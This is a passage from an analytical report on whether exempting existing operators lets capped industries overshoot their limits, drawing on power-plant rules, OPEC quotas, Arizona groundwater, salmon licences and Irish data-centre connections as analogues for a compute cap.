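The 2022 version also estimated how much less sulphur dioxide the exempt boilers would have emitted under New Source Review. The calculation adds up the effects of longer hours, later retirement and dirtier operation. It assumes that coal boilers would have run for the same total number of hours. Each extra hour at an exempt boiler therefore replaces an hour at a regulated one and adds only the difference in their pollution, so the 787 hours do not measure growth in the industry's total output. Bialek and colleagues think this assumption makes their estimate too low, since higher costs would probably have reduced coal use.

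In 1998 about 500 exempt boilers owned by private utilities and commercial or industrial firms emitted 5.2 million short tons of sulphur dioxide. The researchers estimated that 1.6 million tons of this, or 31%, was avoidable (elsewhere in the paper they say around 1.5 million). By 2017 the avoidable amount had fallen to about 0.5 million tons.

Bialek and colleagues also state that emissions would have been lower "by up to 70%", but they do not explain this figure, which is more than twice the share for 1998. It may refer to a later year, because 1998 had the largest avoidable tonnage but not necessarily the largest percentage. For example, if the exempt boilers emitted about 0.7 million tons in 2017, avoiding 0.5 million would be a cut of about 70%. This reading is a guess, and the estimate of about a third for 1998 is better documented.

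The estimate of the harm changed far more between the two versions than the estimates of behaviour did. The 2022 paper estimated that the extra pollution caused $65 billion of damage in 1998 alone. The 2025 version estimates up to $2.5 billion a year in the years it considered, and describes its calculations as conservative.

### What could bias the estimates

The biggest difficulty is that almost all the exempt boilers were old and almost all the regulated ones were newer. If boiler technology improved in ways not captured in the data, exempt boilers should have run less and closed sooner for reasons unrelated to the law. Bialek and colleagues therefore think their estimates are more likely too low than too high. But the estimates could be wrong in either direction if the regression does not correctly account for how hours normally decline with age, and the two groups had few boilers of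 the same age to compare.

The researchers repeated the analysis using only boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, which made the exempt and non-exempt groups more alike, and the results were much weaker. In the simplest regression, the effect of the exemption went from 833 extra operating hours a year to 45 fewer, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In their preferred regression, the smallest exempt boilers still ran about 1,100 hours more, but the effect shrank with size and disappeared at around 640 megawatts. The effect on emission rates was no longer statistically significant, and too few of these boilers had retired to test whether the exemption affected survival.

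Bialek and colleagues suggest that part of the weakening comes from mistakes about which boilers were exempt, which matter more in a smaller sample. When they counted every boiler that started up after the rule as regulated, all three effects were smaller but remained. The checks support the claim that small exempt boilers ran longer, but they give less support to any exact estimate of how many hours longer.

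Another possible problem is that owners who foresaw the rule may have started construction early to escape it, in which case exempt status was not random. Bialek and colleagues consider this unlikely because coal boilers take a long time to plan and only 13 months separated the 1977 law from the cut-off date, but they lacked the data to check.

Boilers could also lose their exemption through a major modification, and the owners with the most to gain were presumably the ones who chose to modify. To avoid this selection bias, the researchers classified each boiler by its original status, even if it later became regulated. Their results therefore measure the effect of starting out exempt, which is probably smaller than the effect of staying exempt. The hours data are also limited to old boilers that had survived until at least 1995.

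### Tightening the standard compared with ending the exemption

Heutel found that tightening the standards for new boilers while keeping the exemption did not raise emissions. This looks more reassuring than the result from Bialek and colleagues, but they studied what would have happened if the exemption had never existed.

His model covers about 1,800 coal, oil and gas boilers a year. Owners can replace a boiler, install a scrubber, switch to cleaner coal or change how much fuel they burn. He treats the standard for new boilers as an implicit tax on emissions per unit of fuel, which exempt boilers do not pay. When he raised this tax by 10%, owners initially replaced about 40 fewer boilers with new coal units, yet total emissions were 10% lower after ten years. When he cut the tax by 10%, owners built about 50 more coal boilers and emissions were 4% higher at the end.

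Heutel also simulated ending the exemption in 1985, when it covered 87% of boilers. In his model, an extra 350 boilers closed in the first year, and by 1995 emissions were about 60% lower than with the exemption. He and Bialek and colleagues agree that the exemption substantially increased pollution. His estimate is larger partly because owners in his model could replace coal with gas or oil, whereas Bialek and colleagues kept the total running time of coal boilers fixed. When Heutel prevented owners from changing fuel, emissions still fell by about 55% because owners installed many more scrubbers.

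Heutel's result depends heavily on the type of rule. When he modelled the policy as a tax on total emissions instead of emissions per unit of fuel, ending the exemption cut emissions by only about 5%. Owners could reduce their tax by running old boilers less, so they had less reason to replace them. He considers this version less realistic for the Clean Air Act, whose standards limit pollution per unit of fuel. But a cap on quantity is closer to a tax on total emissions, so his 60% figure is a poor guide to what an exemption from such a cap would add.

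It is also hard to separate the effect of exemption from the effect of age in Heutel's model. The model relies mainly on boilers aged about 15–25 years, because only this age range included both exempt and regulated units. Heutel could not tell why some of these boilers were exempt. If owners of boilers that were costly to clean up had successfully lobbied for exemption, the model would overstate the rule's effect.

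### Other evidence on retirement and investment

Bushnell and Wolfram compared retirements from 1981 to 2002 in areas with different air quality to test whether old plants stayed open longest where a replacement would face the strictest rules. Power plants in counties that failed the ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire. This was unexpected because new plants faced tougher requirements in counties that failed federal standards, which should have made old plants there more valuable. They suggest that pressure from state and local officials, or the chance to sell pollution rights to another business, outweighed the value of the exemption.

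The pattern changed when the researchers considered the rest of the state. Plants in a county that failed the standard were less likely to retire if many other counties in the state also failed it, perhaps because there were fewer nearby places to build a cheaper replacement. This fits the theory, but the evidence is only suggestive, because states with widespread air pollution differ from others in many ways and the researchers called their measure of regional air quality crude.

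Bushnell and Wolfram also examined the modification rule during the tougher enforcement of 1998 to 2002. Their comparison group was coal plants that already had scrubbers, whose owners had little to lose if a project ended the exemption. Plants without scrubbers cut their capital spending more than the comparison group did. They showed little sign of changing their spending on operations and maintenance or becoming less fuel-efficient. A later version of the paper, *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, reports no discernible effect on emissions.

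These results suggest that a modification rule can discourage owners from upgrading exempt plants if the government enforces it. They do not show that the rule stops owners from running their existing equipment longer. They also cast doubt on the industry's claim that enforcement would make old plants much less efficient, at least over five years.

According to Bialek and colleagues, Coysh and co-authors (2020) compared coal plants across countries and found that plants retired at a significantly higher age where rules differed more between old and new plants. The American findings are therefore less likely to reflect something peculiar to American utilities. But countries that protect old plants from pollution rules may also protect them in other ways, such as through subsidies, so the comparison does not isolate the exemption's effect.

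Exempt plants do not always stay open longer. Bialek and colleagues also cite a 1999 study in which Arik Levinson found no significant link between exemptions and the age of facilities among American commercial printers and paint manufacturers. Compliance may have cost too little in those industries to affect whether plants closed.

Power companies may also have reacted well before the rules took effect. In *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* (2021), Clay, Jha and colleagues analysed records of almost every American fossil-fuel plant over those years. They found that the 1970 Act caused large and lasting falls in output and productivity, but only at plants opened before 1963. Congress passed a much weaker Clean Air Act that year, which signalled that federal regulation was coming. They also found historical evidence that utilities took this into account when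 designing and siting later plants.

Those findings can be consistent with the evidence that exempt plants ran more, because the 1970 Act also required states to meet air-quality standards, and state rules could restrict old plants that were exempt from the federal standard for new ones. Bialek and colleagues adjusted for such rules to isolate the later effect of New Source Review. The utilities' early reaction makes it harder to choose a baseline, because a comparison that starts just before a law passes may miss changes firms have already made.

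### Free permits inside a cap: the Acid Rain Program

The Acid Rain Program, the American sulphur dioxide market, capped the combined emissions of old and new plants. It began in 1995, mainly with large coal plants, and expanded in 2000 to all major power plants. Each permit allowed a plant to emit one ton of sulphur dioxide.

Regulators set a boiler's free allocation by multiplying its average annual fuel use in 1985–87, measured in heat, by a fixed emission rate, then adjusting the result so that all allocations added up to the cap. Suppose a boiler burned 10 trillion Btu of coal a year and the rate was 1.2 pounds per million Btu. It would receive 6,000 one-ton permits a year before the adjustment. If its coal released 3 pounds per million Btu, it would emit 15,000 tons, so the owner would have to cut emissions or buy 9,000 permits. Running the boiler 10% more would require another 1,500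 permits, which someone else would have to give up. Under New Source Review, the owner of an exempt boiler could run it 10% more without offsetting the extra pollution.

New plants got no free permits, so the program still favoured incumbents financially. Yet according to EPA figures, emissions from the power plants in the program fell from about 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 8.9 million in 2007, already just under the final annual cap of 8.95 million that applied from 2010. Owners could save unused permits, so emissions in a single year could exceed that year's allocation, but not the number of permits issued up to that point. Cheaper rail transport of low-sulphur coal also helped, so the cap did not cause the whole reduction.

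The program did not remove the advantage of boilers exempt from New Source Review. Bialek and colleagues found that exempt boilers kept running longer hours than regulated ones throughout its first 15 years, even after adjusting for permit prices. Every plant now paid for its pollution, but only regulated plants had to run a scrubber regardless of permit prices.

The overlap also means that the estimate of 1.6 million avoidable tons in 1998 probably overstates how much the exemption added to national emissions over time, though not how much it added at the exempt boilers themselves. If exempt boilers in the program had emitted less, their owners would have needed fewer permits and could have sold or saved the rest. Other plants, or the same owners in a later year, could then have used those permits to emit more, and the estimate does not account for this.

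### Indonesia's moratorium on new forest concessions

In May 2011 Indonesia stopped issuing new licences for oil palm plantations, timber plantations and logging in primary forest and on peatland. Companies with existing licences, known as concessions, could continue. The moratorium, which the government made permanent in 2019, is closer to a cap than New Source Review is, because it restricts the area open to an activity. But it set no ceiling on total clearing, and exempt companies could clear any forest that remained in their concessions without a new licence.

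*Reductions in emissions from deforestation from Indonesia's moratorium on new oil palm, timber, and logging concessions* (Busch et al., 2015) estimated the moratorium's likely effect using data from the decade before it began. Busch and colleagues compared deforestation on land with and without a concession, adjusting for other differences such as potential farm income. Granting an oil palm concession raised deforestation at the site by 17–127%, a timber concession by 44–129%, and a logging concession by 3–11%.

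The researchers then calculated that if the moratorium had applied from 2000 to 2010, emissions from deforestation would have been 2.8–7.2% lower assuming no clearing moved elsewhere, or 2.5–6.4% lower after allowing for such moves. This implies leakage of about 11–12%. That figure is a model's estimate of clearing displaced to any other land, so it doesn't measure what holders of existing concessions did.

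Exempting existing concessions limited what the moratorium could achieve, even if the exempt companies cleared no more land than they otherwise would have. Busch and colleagues attributed 15.0% of emissions from deforestation and peat damage to new concessions, 21.1% to existing ones, and 58.7% to land outside both concessions and protected areas. They concluded that Indonesia could have reached its target of a 26% cut in emissions only by also covering existing concessions and dealing with deforestation outside concessions.

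*Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia's moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective yet contribute little to Paris pledges* (Groom, Palmer and Sileci, 2022) compares changes in tree cover after the moratorium began, up to 2018, between forest inside the moratorium area and matched forest outside it. Dryland forest inside the area kept at most 0.65% more cover on average, while the moratorium had no detectable effect on peatland forest. The estimated total saving was 68–87 million tons of carbon dioxide over the period. This would be an overestimate if some clearing moved from the moratorium area to the comparison forest.

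Neither study isolates how holders of existing concessions responded to the moratorium. Busch and colleagues used data from before it began, so they could not observe a response, and Groom and colleagues measured the benefit to the protected forest. Companies would have cleared some land inside old concessions after 2011 anyway, so clearing there is not enough to show overshoot. To measure the response, researchers would have to compare clearing in existing concessions before and after May 2011 with clearing on similar land that the moratorium did not affect. Such land would be hard to find, because a nationwide restriction could change land and crop prices throughout the country.

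## The record of production caps: oil quotas, groundwater and fishing licences

Studies of power plants and forests can compare exempt operators with similar regulated ones, but the rules they examine set no overall limit. The records of oil quotas, groundwater and fishing licences usually include a stated limit and regular figures, so researchers can often tell whether an industry exceeded the limit and who was responsible. These records rarely include a good comparison group, so it is harder to tell whether the exemption caused the excess.

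### OPEC's cut of 2017

In November 2016 the members of OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries, agreed to hold their combined output at around 32.5 million barrels a day for six months from January 2017, 1.2 million below their October level. Eleven members accepted quotas, including Iran, whose quota was slightly above its output because its production was still recovering from sanctions. Libya and Nigeria had no quotas because conflict had already reduced their production.

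Libya pumped 620,000 barrels a day in December 2016 and Nigeria 1.44 million, according to S&P Global Platts' *OPEC Output Slumps in December* (2017), a survey of industry officials and analysts. Nigeria's figure was low partly because maintenance had halved shipments of one of its main export grades. The survey's panellists doubted that Libyan output would rise sharply in the coming months without significant investment. A Platts editor warned that the deal would unravel if both countries recovered quickly and other members' compliance slipped.

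The target left little room for either country to recover. The quotas listed in S&P Global Platts' *OPEC Output Up 270,000 at 32.12 million b/d* (2017) add up to 29.80 million b/d. OPEC also counted Indonesia's output of about 730,000 b/d towards the target, although Indonesia had just suspended its membership. That leaves 1.97 million b/d for Libya and Nigeria combined, but they had produced about 2.2 million in October. If they had stayed at that level and every country with a quota had met it exactly, the total would still have been about 0.2 million b/d too high. The remainder of 1.97 million may not match any OPEC forecast for the two countries, and OPEC described the target as approximate.

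The table uses Platts surveys from three points in 2017 to split the excess between the exempt countries and the members with quotas. All figures are in millions of barrels a day.

| Period | Output of Libya and Nigeria | Above the implied 1.97 | Other members against their quotas | Total against the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 2.35 | +0.38 | −0.04 | +0.34 |
| May | 2.46 | +0.49 | −0.14 | +0.35 |
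| July | 2.80 | +0.83 | +0.09 | +0.92 |

The July figures come from Oil Review Middle East's *Platts* (2017), which gives total output of 32.82 million b/d and a "nominal ceiling" of around 31.9 million. The ceiling was lower than the original agreement's 32.5 million because OPEC's membership had changed, which did not make the cap stricter for the other members. Removing Indonesia lowered it to 31.77 million. The remaining 0.13 million was probably added for Equatorial Guinea, a small producer that joined in May and brought the number of members with quotas from 11 to 12.

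Libya and Nigeria therefore accounted for about 90% of the excess in July, if 1.97 million b/d is the right benchmark for them. If the benchmark is their October output instead, they had added about 0.6 million b/d, half of the 1.2 million that OPEC had promised to cut. Of the remaining excess, about 0.2 million came from a target that was too low from the start and 0.1 million from members with quotas.

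Platts estimated that members with quotas averaged 114% compliance from January to July, meaning they cut 14% more than they had promised. The excess of 920,000 b/d, however, is for July alone. That month they produced slightly more than their quotas allowed, partly because Saudi Arabia raised output to meet summer demand for air conditioning. Iraq was also about 130,000 b/d over its quota. The International Energy Agency's estimate of compliance was lower, averaging 87% for the year to October, according to JPT's *OPEC, Non-OPEC Partnership Extends Production Cuts Through 2018* (2017). On a cut of 1.2 million b/d, that would be a shortfall of about 160,000 b/d. Members with quotas would then be responsible for more of the excess, although the exempt countries' growth would still be several times larger than that shortfall.

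### Whether the exemption caused the excess

Oil output in Libya and Nigeria would probably have recovered without the cap. Libyan output had already risen by almost 400,000 b/d in the four months to December 2016, after three eastern oil ports reopened and two large fields restarted. Nigeria's output rose in May 2017 after exports from the Forcados terminal resumed. Political and military events caused most of these changes. Higher prices seem an unlikely explanation, since oil was still below $50 a barrel in June 2017, though the price might have been even lower without the cut.

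The exemption nevertheless let both countries keep all of their recovery in output. By July it could plausibly have added at most about 0.6 million b/d, which is how much lower production would have been if OPEC had held them to their October output and they had complied. The exemption would have added almost nothing if the two governments would have ignored a quota or refused to join an agreement that gave them one.

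Iran's treatment suggests that OPEC did not have to exempt a recovering producer completely. Like Libya and Nigeria, Iran was recovering from a shock, but OPEC let it raise output to a fixed quota of about 3.80 million b/d. Its output rose from 3.69 million in December to 3.82 million in July, only slightly over the limit. The quota may not have been what stopped it, however, because analysts quoted in S&P Global Platts' *OPEC Achieves 98.5% of Agreed Cuts* (2017) thought Iran could not increase production much without new investment.

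Other members tolerated some of the growth. In July the Saudi energy minister, Khalid al-Falih, said that the market could absorb another 800,000 to 1 million b/d from OPEC and its partners, including Libya and Nigeria. But by 30 November the group had persuaded the two countries to limit their output to their 2017 highs, a combined 2.8 million b/d. The limit matched their July output and was slightly above the 2.7 million b/d they pumped in October, so it prevented further growth without requiring a cut.

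The limit also permitted the earlier excess. Adding 2.8 million b/d to the other members' quotas gives about 32.7 million, so every member could comply while the group produced roughly 0.8 million b/d more than its original ceiling of 31.9 million. In December OPEC pumped 32.47 million b/d, according to a Bloomberg survey reported in World Oil's *OPEC holds production steady as compliance exceeds promised cuts*, which put compliance among the members that had quotas at 121%.

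Some of that apparent restraint was involuntary. Venezuela produced 1.81 million b/d in December, about 160,000 below its quota, because its economy was collapsing. Compliance figures include such falls as well as deliberate cuts. If Venezuela had been exempt, its decline would have looked like evidence that exemptions are harmless.

### Later OPEC exemptions

OPEC and its partners exempted Iran, Venezuela and Libya from the new cuts that began in January 2019. Together, the three countries produced far less in 2020 than when the cuts began. American sanctions sharply reduced Iranian exports, Venezuelan production continued to fall, and a blockade shut down most of Libya's output for much of 2020.

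Libyan output passed 1 million barrels a day within months of the blockade ending in September 2020, and Iran's production later grew despite sanctions. Libya, Iran and Venezuela were all still exempt in 2025. The later exemptions show that an exempt producer's output can fall as well as rise when war or sanctions determine how much it can pump. They also suggest that low output at the time of exemption is a poor guide to future output, because whatever is limiting production can disappear within a few months.

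### Arizona's Groundwater Management Act

Arizona's groundwater law is a longer test of whether an exempt group shrinks as legislators expect. By 1977 the state was pumping 2.5 million acre-feet more groundwater a year than nature and people put back (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons). In 1980 the legislature created management areas around the main cities and farming districts. It set a goal of reaching safe-yield, a balance between pumping and recharge, by 2025 in the Phoenix, Tucson and Prescott areas.

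The commission that prepared the law first proposed reducing everyone's pumping proportionally. Farmers, who used the most water, opposed the idea, and it was dropped during negotiations, according to a 2021 report from the Morrison Institute at Arizona State University. Kathleen Ferris, who co-wrote the report, had directed the commission.

Legislators instead gave existing users grandfathered rights. Farmers could continue to irrigate land irrigated between 1975 and the start of 1980, but nobody could irrigate new land. Industrial users could keep pumping their historical amounts indefinitely. Cities and water companies could continue serving their areas and drill new wells as those areas grew. None of these groups had to replace the water they pumped, but developers of new subdivisions had to prove a 100-year water supply, and since 1995 the state's rules have generally required renewable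 water or replenishment for that growth.

Grandfathered users must still meet conservation requirements set by the state's water department, ADWR, including limits on how much water a farm may use per acre. But in its plan for the Phoenix area, the department acknowledged that even within these limits, grandfathered users may legally pump far more than the amount consistent with safe-yield.

The goal is also weaker than a cap. The law defines safe-yield as something that the state "attempts to achieve", and nobody faces a penalty if it fails. ADWR's assessment of data from 1985 to 2019 found the following in the five original areas:

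| Area | Goal | Years without overdraft, out of 35 | Long-term position in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Safe-yield by 2025 | 6 | Overdraft of just under 10% of total water demand |
| Tucson | Safe-yield by 2025 | 11 | Surplus of about 8% |
| Prescott | Safe-yield by 2025 | 6 | Overdraft of about 75% |
| Pinal | Preserve farming while saving water for other uses | 4 | Overdraft of 19% |
| Santa Cruz | Maintain safe-yield and prevent long-term falls in local water tables | 4 | Overdraft of about 80% |

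The Arizona Department of Water Resources (ADWR) concluded that Tucson was at or near safe-yield but might not stay there. According to ADWR's *AMA Conservation Programs Report* (2025), most of the five Active Management Areas (AMAs) had missed their goals by the end of 2025.

### How much of the overdraft was grandfathered pumping

State figures cited by the Morrison Institute show that Phoenix users pumped more than 376,000 acre-feet of groundwater a year between 2012 and 2016 without replenishing it. Cities and water companies accounted for over 122,000 and industry for almost 98,000, leaving about 156,000, or 41%, for farms.

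Only the farm share is clearly grandfathered, because the law prohibits irrigating new land. The industrial figure combines old rights with permits that the state has issued since 1980. The municipal figure includes water for subdivisions planned before 1995 and for new customers outside subdivisions. The Governor's Water Augmentation, Innovation and Conservation Council's *Executive Summary* (2021) describes the pumping as lawful in all sectors, so the overdraft does not depend on widespread cheating.

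Farm pumping in Phoenix was large enough to account for the area's average overdraft. The state estimates the cumulative overdraft for 1985–2017 at about 3.77 million acre-feet, or 114,000 a year. ADWR assumes that 30% of the water used on farms seeps back underground, so stopping 156,000 acre-feet of farm pumping would save about 109,000 a year. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods, and it assumes that the land would have stayed idle. The overdraft is also uncertain. Before the state corrected an error that counted some canal seepage twice, its cumulative figure was 1.24 million acre-feet.

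The effect of grandfathered pumping depended heavily on how much other water was available, since Tucson and Phoenix had the same basic exemption but different outcomes. Between 2012 and 2016, users in Tucson pumped nearly 159,000 acre-feet a year without replenishing it, yet the area had a small long-term surplus in 2019. ADWR attributes the surplus to imported Colorado River water, which replaced local groundwater while total demand stayed flat or fell slightly.

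In Prescott, natural outflows often exceed recharge even without additional pumping. Small household wells add to the overdraft. The law generally exempts wells, old or new, that pump 35 gallons a minute or less, because legislators thought their effect would be negligible and regulating thousands of them would be burdensome. Santa Cruz has a shallow aquifer that responds quickly to wet and dry years. Its results also depend on treated wastewater, most of it from Mexico, and on pumping in the neighbouring Tucson area.

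Groundwater use across the original areas had fallen substantially since 1985 but began to rise in 2015 as shortages on the Colorado River grew. In 2022 the river's first official shortage reduced deliveries to central Arizona. Pinal was particularly exposed because it got 30–40% of its water from the river.

Development under the newer rules put further pressure on groundwater. In 1993 legislators let developers build on land with no renewable supply if a special district later replaced the groundwater used. By December 2024 more than 311,000 housing lots had joined the scheme, about 90,000 of them not yet built on, according to the Kyl Center for Water Policy's *More Elusive Than Ever* (2025). The district can replenish water far from the wells that pumped it, so a local aquifer can decline even when the district replaces all the water used. The district also relies heavily on Colorado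 River water that may not be available.

### Why the exempt farms did not shrink as expected

The law's drafters expected cities to expand onto farmland and replace water-intensive crops with houses. Alfalfa uses about 5 acre-feet of water per acre each year, and one acre-foot supplies about three homes. Replacing an acre of alfalfa with four houses would cut water use from 5 acre-feet to about 1.3. But much of the growth was on empty desert. If the alfalfa stays and the four houses are built on desert, total use rises to about 6.3 acre-feet.

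Farmers in the Phoenix area retired about 192,000 acres from irrigation after 1985, but farm water demand stayed stable from 2005. The Morrison Institute says the most likely reason is that farmers brought fallow land back into production. That land already had grandfathered rights, so the unused rights worked like spare capacity at an exempt power plant.

Farmers exceeded expectations simply by continuing to farm, so the outcome resembles the longer life of old boilers more than a rush to expand. Phoenix farms in an alternative conservation programme also applied about 18% more water per acre than other farms, even though the law required the programme to save at least as much water. ADWR suggested that differences in crops, a second crop each year or the use of fallow land might explain this. Farms chose which programme to join, so the comparison does not prove that the programme caused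 the higher use.

Officials saw early that the law was unlikely to meet its goal. The department's first plan for Phoenix forecast an overdraft of 365,000 acre-feet in 2025, and its third plan raised the figure to 431,000. These forecasts proved unreliable, and the department later stopped making them, but they show that within a few years administrators no longer shared the assumption in the law.

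Attempts to reduce old rights achieved little. From 2006 the state could charge a fee of up to $2 per acre-foot to fund buying and retiring them. ADWR estimated that 20 years of purchases in the Phoenix area would save about 24,000 acre-feet a year if land prices did not rise. That is roughly 6% of the unreplenished pumping in 2012–16. In 2001 a governor's commission proposed time limits on some industrial and other non-irrigation rights and a tax on certain groundwater users, but the legislation failed the next year.

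Even so, a law without grandfathered rights may not have been achievable. The Morrison Institute criticises those rights but says that pumping would have been "far, far greater" without the Act. This is plausible because the Act stopped new irrigation and pushed cities towards other supplies. The Act as a whole almost certainly reduced pumping compared with no law, though its exemption probably left much more in place than equal cuts for everyone would have.

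### Look-back rules in newer areas

Arizona has since added management areas around Douglas, which voters created in December 2022, and Willcox, which ADWR's director created in January 2025. In these areas, farmers may irrigate only land that was legally irrigated in the previous five years. That period ends when officials give notice that they are starting the designation process or call the election (Arizona Legislature, 2025). Farmers therefore cannot gain the right to irrigate new land by watering it after the announcement, although those who anticipated it could still have expanded in time.

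Users must apply for a certificate within 15 months of an area's designation, according to ADWR. The state then calculates how much water the land may receive. In an ADWR example for Douglas, a farm's 100 acres of pecans need 4.97 acre-feet of water per acre. Officials divide this by an assumed irrigation efficiency of 83%, which gives an allowance of 5.99 acre-feet per acre, or 599 acre-feet for the whole farm. The assumed efficiency for farms of 500 acres or more is 85%, so they receive slightly less water per acre.

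This kind of exemption limits the group's expansion by setting a maximum for each user, but the maximums together can still exceed what the aquifer can supply. A longer look-back period also brings in land that farmers have already stopped watering. In 2025 legislators passed a bill that would have based irrigation rights on the previous ten years instead of the previous five, retroactive to August 2022. ADWR's *Weekly Legislative Update* (2025) records that the governor vetoed it on 2 May.

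Other proposals would let exempt rights move to new users. In 2025 legislators and ADWR each considered letting farmers exchange irrigation rights for credits that support new housing. If the credits allow less pumping than the farm used, total use could fall sooner than it would by waiting for farmers to sell. But retiring rights that a farmer no longer uses saves no water, and credits for such rights would increase pumping.

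### Fishing boats that grew under a licence limit

A limit on the number of operators can fail even when the number falls, if those who remain can expand. In 1969 Canada restricted entry to British Columbia's salmon fishery. Boats with an established catch could keep fishing, while newcomers generally had to take over an existing licence. The government wanted to reduce the fleet, but at first it did not limit the size of replacement boats, so owners could switch to bigger and more powerful ones.

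Officials responded by requiring the tonnage of a new boat to match the tonnage it replaced. Owners then retired several small boats and combined their tonnage to build one large vessel. They could also install stronger engines, better electronics and faster gear without adding tonnage. Economists call this response capital stuffing. It left the fleet with fewer boats but more fishing power. A federal commission under the economist Peter Pearse concluded in 1982 that the fleet's capacity was still far greater than the fishery needed.

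Suppose a limit covers 100 boats that can each catch 10 tonnes of fish a day. Owners retire 20 of them and double the daily capacity of 40 others. The remaining 80 boats can catch 1,200 tonnes a day, 20% more than the original 100 could.

Bigger boats did not necessarily increase the salmon catch, because managers could shorten the fishing season. If the fleet in the example is allowed 30,000 tonnes, it reaches that amount in 25 days instead of 30. Its capacity exceeds what the licence limit was meant to allow, but its catch stays within the 30,000 tonnes. The extra capacity wastes investment, shortens the season and gives managers less time to correct a mistake. Without a separate control on the catch, it could also lead to more fishing.

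The licence limit's share of the growth is difficult to estimate. Salmon prices rose in the 1970s and fishing technology improved, so owners would have had reasons to upgrade in an open fishery too. An open fishery would also have had more newcomers. The replacement rules are better evidence of the mechanism than the fleet's growth is, because owners changed how they expanded when officials changed what the rules counted.

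### What a handful of cases can establish

Each of these cases has a stated limit or goal, an identifiable group of exempt operators and a public record of what followed. Those requirements favour oil, because traders pay for monthly surveys, and places such as Arizona, where the law requires groundwater users to report how much they pump. They exclude informal caps and industries that publish little. The cases are therefore not a representative sample, and no such sample of caps with exemptions exists.

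Overshoot probably looks more common than it is, because a missed target leads to inquiries, newspaper reports and proposals for reform, while an exempt group whose output declines leaves few records. The later OPEC exemptions are useful here because they include years when exempt output fell.

Another selection effect may cause past exemptions to understate what would happen if a government exempted an industry that was already growing quickly. Governments are more likely to exempt operators they expect to stay small or disappear, as Arizona's legislators expected of farms. OPEC's selection was biased in a different way, because it exempted countries whose output was unusually low and therefore more likely to recover than that of countries chosen at random.

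Counting successes and failures is therefore a poor way to estimate how often exemptions cause overshoot. The cases are more useful for showing how exemptions can cause it and which other explanations to check. The table compares the cases on the three benchmarks set out earlier.

| Case | Limit or goal | Exempt group | Total against the limit | Exempt group against what drafters assumed | Effect compared with no exemption | Main rival explanation |
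|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC, July 2017 | About 31.9 million b/d | Libya and Nigeria | 0.92 million b/d over | About 0.83 million b/d over the implied level | Between zero and about 0.6 million b/d | Recovery from conflict |
| OPEC, 2019–20 | Cuts by other members | Iran, Venezuela and Libya | No ceiling covered the exempt countries | No stated level, but output fell | Unknown | Sanctions, economic collapse and a blockade |
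| Phoenix groundwater | Safe-yield by 2025 | Users with rights from before the 1980 law | In overdraft in 2019 | Farm use fell less than expected | Probably more pumping than under equal cuts | Building on desert land, new permits and river shortages |
| Tucson groundwater | Safe-yield by 2025 | Users with rights from before the 1980 law | Small surplus in 2019 | Unknown | Unknown | Imported river water hid the effect of old pumping |
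| Prescott groundwater | Safe-yield by 2025 | Users with old rights, and small wells of any age | In overdraft in 2019 | Small wells mattered more than expected | Unknown | Natural outflows and lack of imported water |
| British Columbia salmon | A restricted number of licensed boats | Boats with an established catch | Number of boats fell | Fishing power grew | Unknown | Higher fish prices and better technology |

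## The record of limits on computing: data centres, cryptocurrency mining and chip exports

Several governments have limited the electricity connections and chips that large-scale computing needs, and have mostly exempted existing operators. These limits resemble a compute cap more closely than oil quotas or fishing licences do, because the exempt groups own data centres, mining computers and AI chips. Ireland is the most useful case because its statistics office publishes data centres' electricity use for every quarter from 2015 to 2025.

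### Ireland's halt on new connections

By mid-2021 data centres used about 14% of Ireland's electricity, and EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, had raised concerns about the security of supply. In June the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), consulted on three options: leaving the connection process alone, connecting no new data centres for several years, or telling the grid operators to judge each application by new criteria. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *The CRU's 3 criteria for the connection of data centres*, the regulator thought demand would quickly outstrip supply under the first option. Philip Lee, another Irish law firm, writes that the CRU rejected a formal moratorium as contrary to government policy.

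The regulator therefore chose the criteria, in a direction of 23 November 2021 described on the Irish parliament's website (Oireachtas, 2024). Grid operators had to consider whether a proposed data centre was in an area where the network was short of capacity, whether it could provide its own generators or storage, and whether it could cut its consumption on request. If they were not satisfied, they were not to process the application.

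In practice this stopped almost all new data centres. RTÉ's *No new data centres for the capital for the foreseeable future* reported in January 2022 that EirGrid would connect no new data centres in Dublin and would consider applications elsewhere case by case. Philip Lee says that grid operators made virtually no new connection offers after November 2021. About 97% of the country's data-centre capacity is in greater Dublin, so a halt there was close to a national halt.

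The direction exempted data centres that were already connected and those whose developers held a fully signed connection agreement, so an "existing" data centre could be one that nobody had built yet. Applications still in process were not exempt, so a developer could not avoid the criteria just by applying quickly. But a developer close to signing had about five months between the consultation and the decision to finish. Electricity use does not show whether developers hurried to sign, because a data centre may draw little power until years after its owner signs.

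Each exempt site still had its own ceiling, called its maximum import capacity, which is the most power it may draw from the grid at any moment. An owner with an agreement for 100 megawatts who was using 40 in 2021 could go up to 100 without asking for permission. But the regulator set no national ceiling on the total, so the growth that followed was lawful. Ireland is therefore an example of how an exempt group grows, but not of one breaching a national cap.

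### Electricity use before and after the halt

The metered electricity figures below come from the CSO, Ireland's national statistics office, and the increases are calculated from them. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours.

| Year | Data-centre use (GWh) | Increase on previous year (GWh) | Increase (%) | Share of all metered use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,490 | 308 | 14% | 9% |
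| 2020 | 3,030 | 540 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 982 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 1,261 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 1,066 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 634 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 690 | 10% | 23% |

Data centres used 91% more electricity in 2025 than in 2021, while use by all other customers rose by about 3%. If grid operators made virtually no new offers in those years, nearly all of the extra 3,651 GWh must have gone to sites that the direction exempted. The totals contain some error because electricity meters do not record a customer's type of business. The CSO instead identifies data centres by searching for the names of known operators, reading industry reports and examining the heaviest users. The resulting error is unlikely to explain a near-doubling in use.

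Growth was fastest just after the halt. Fourth-quarter use rose 36% from 2021 to 2022, then 14%, 10% and 9% in the next three years. This pattern is consistent with owners filling buildings they had planned and contracted for well before the rules changed.

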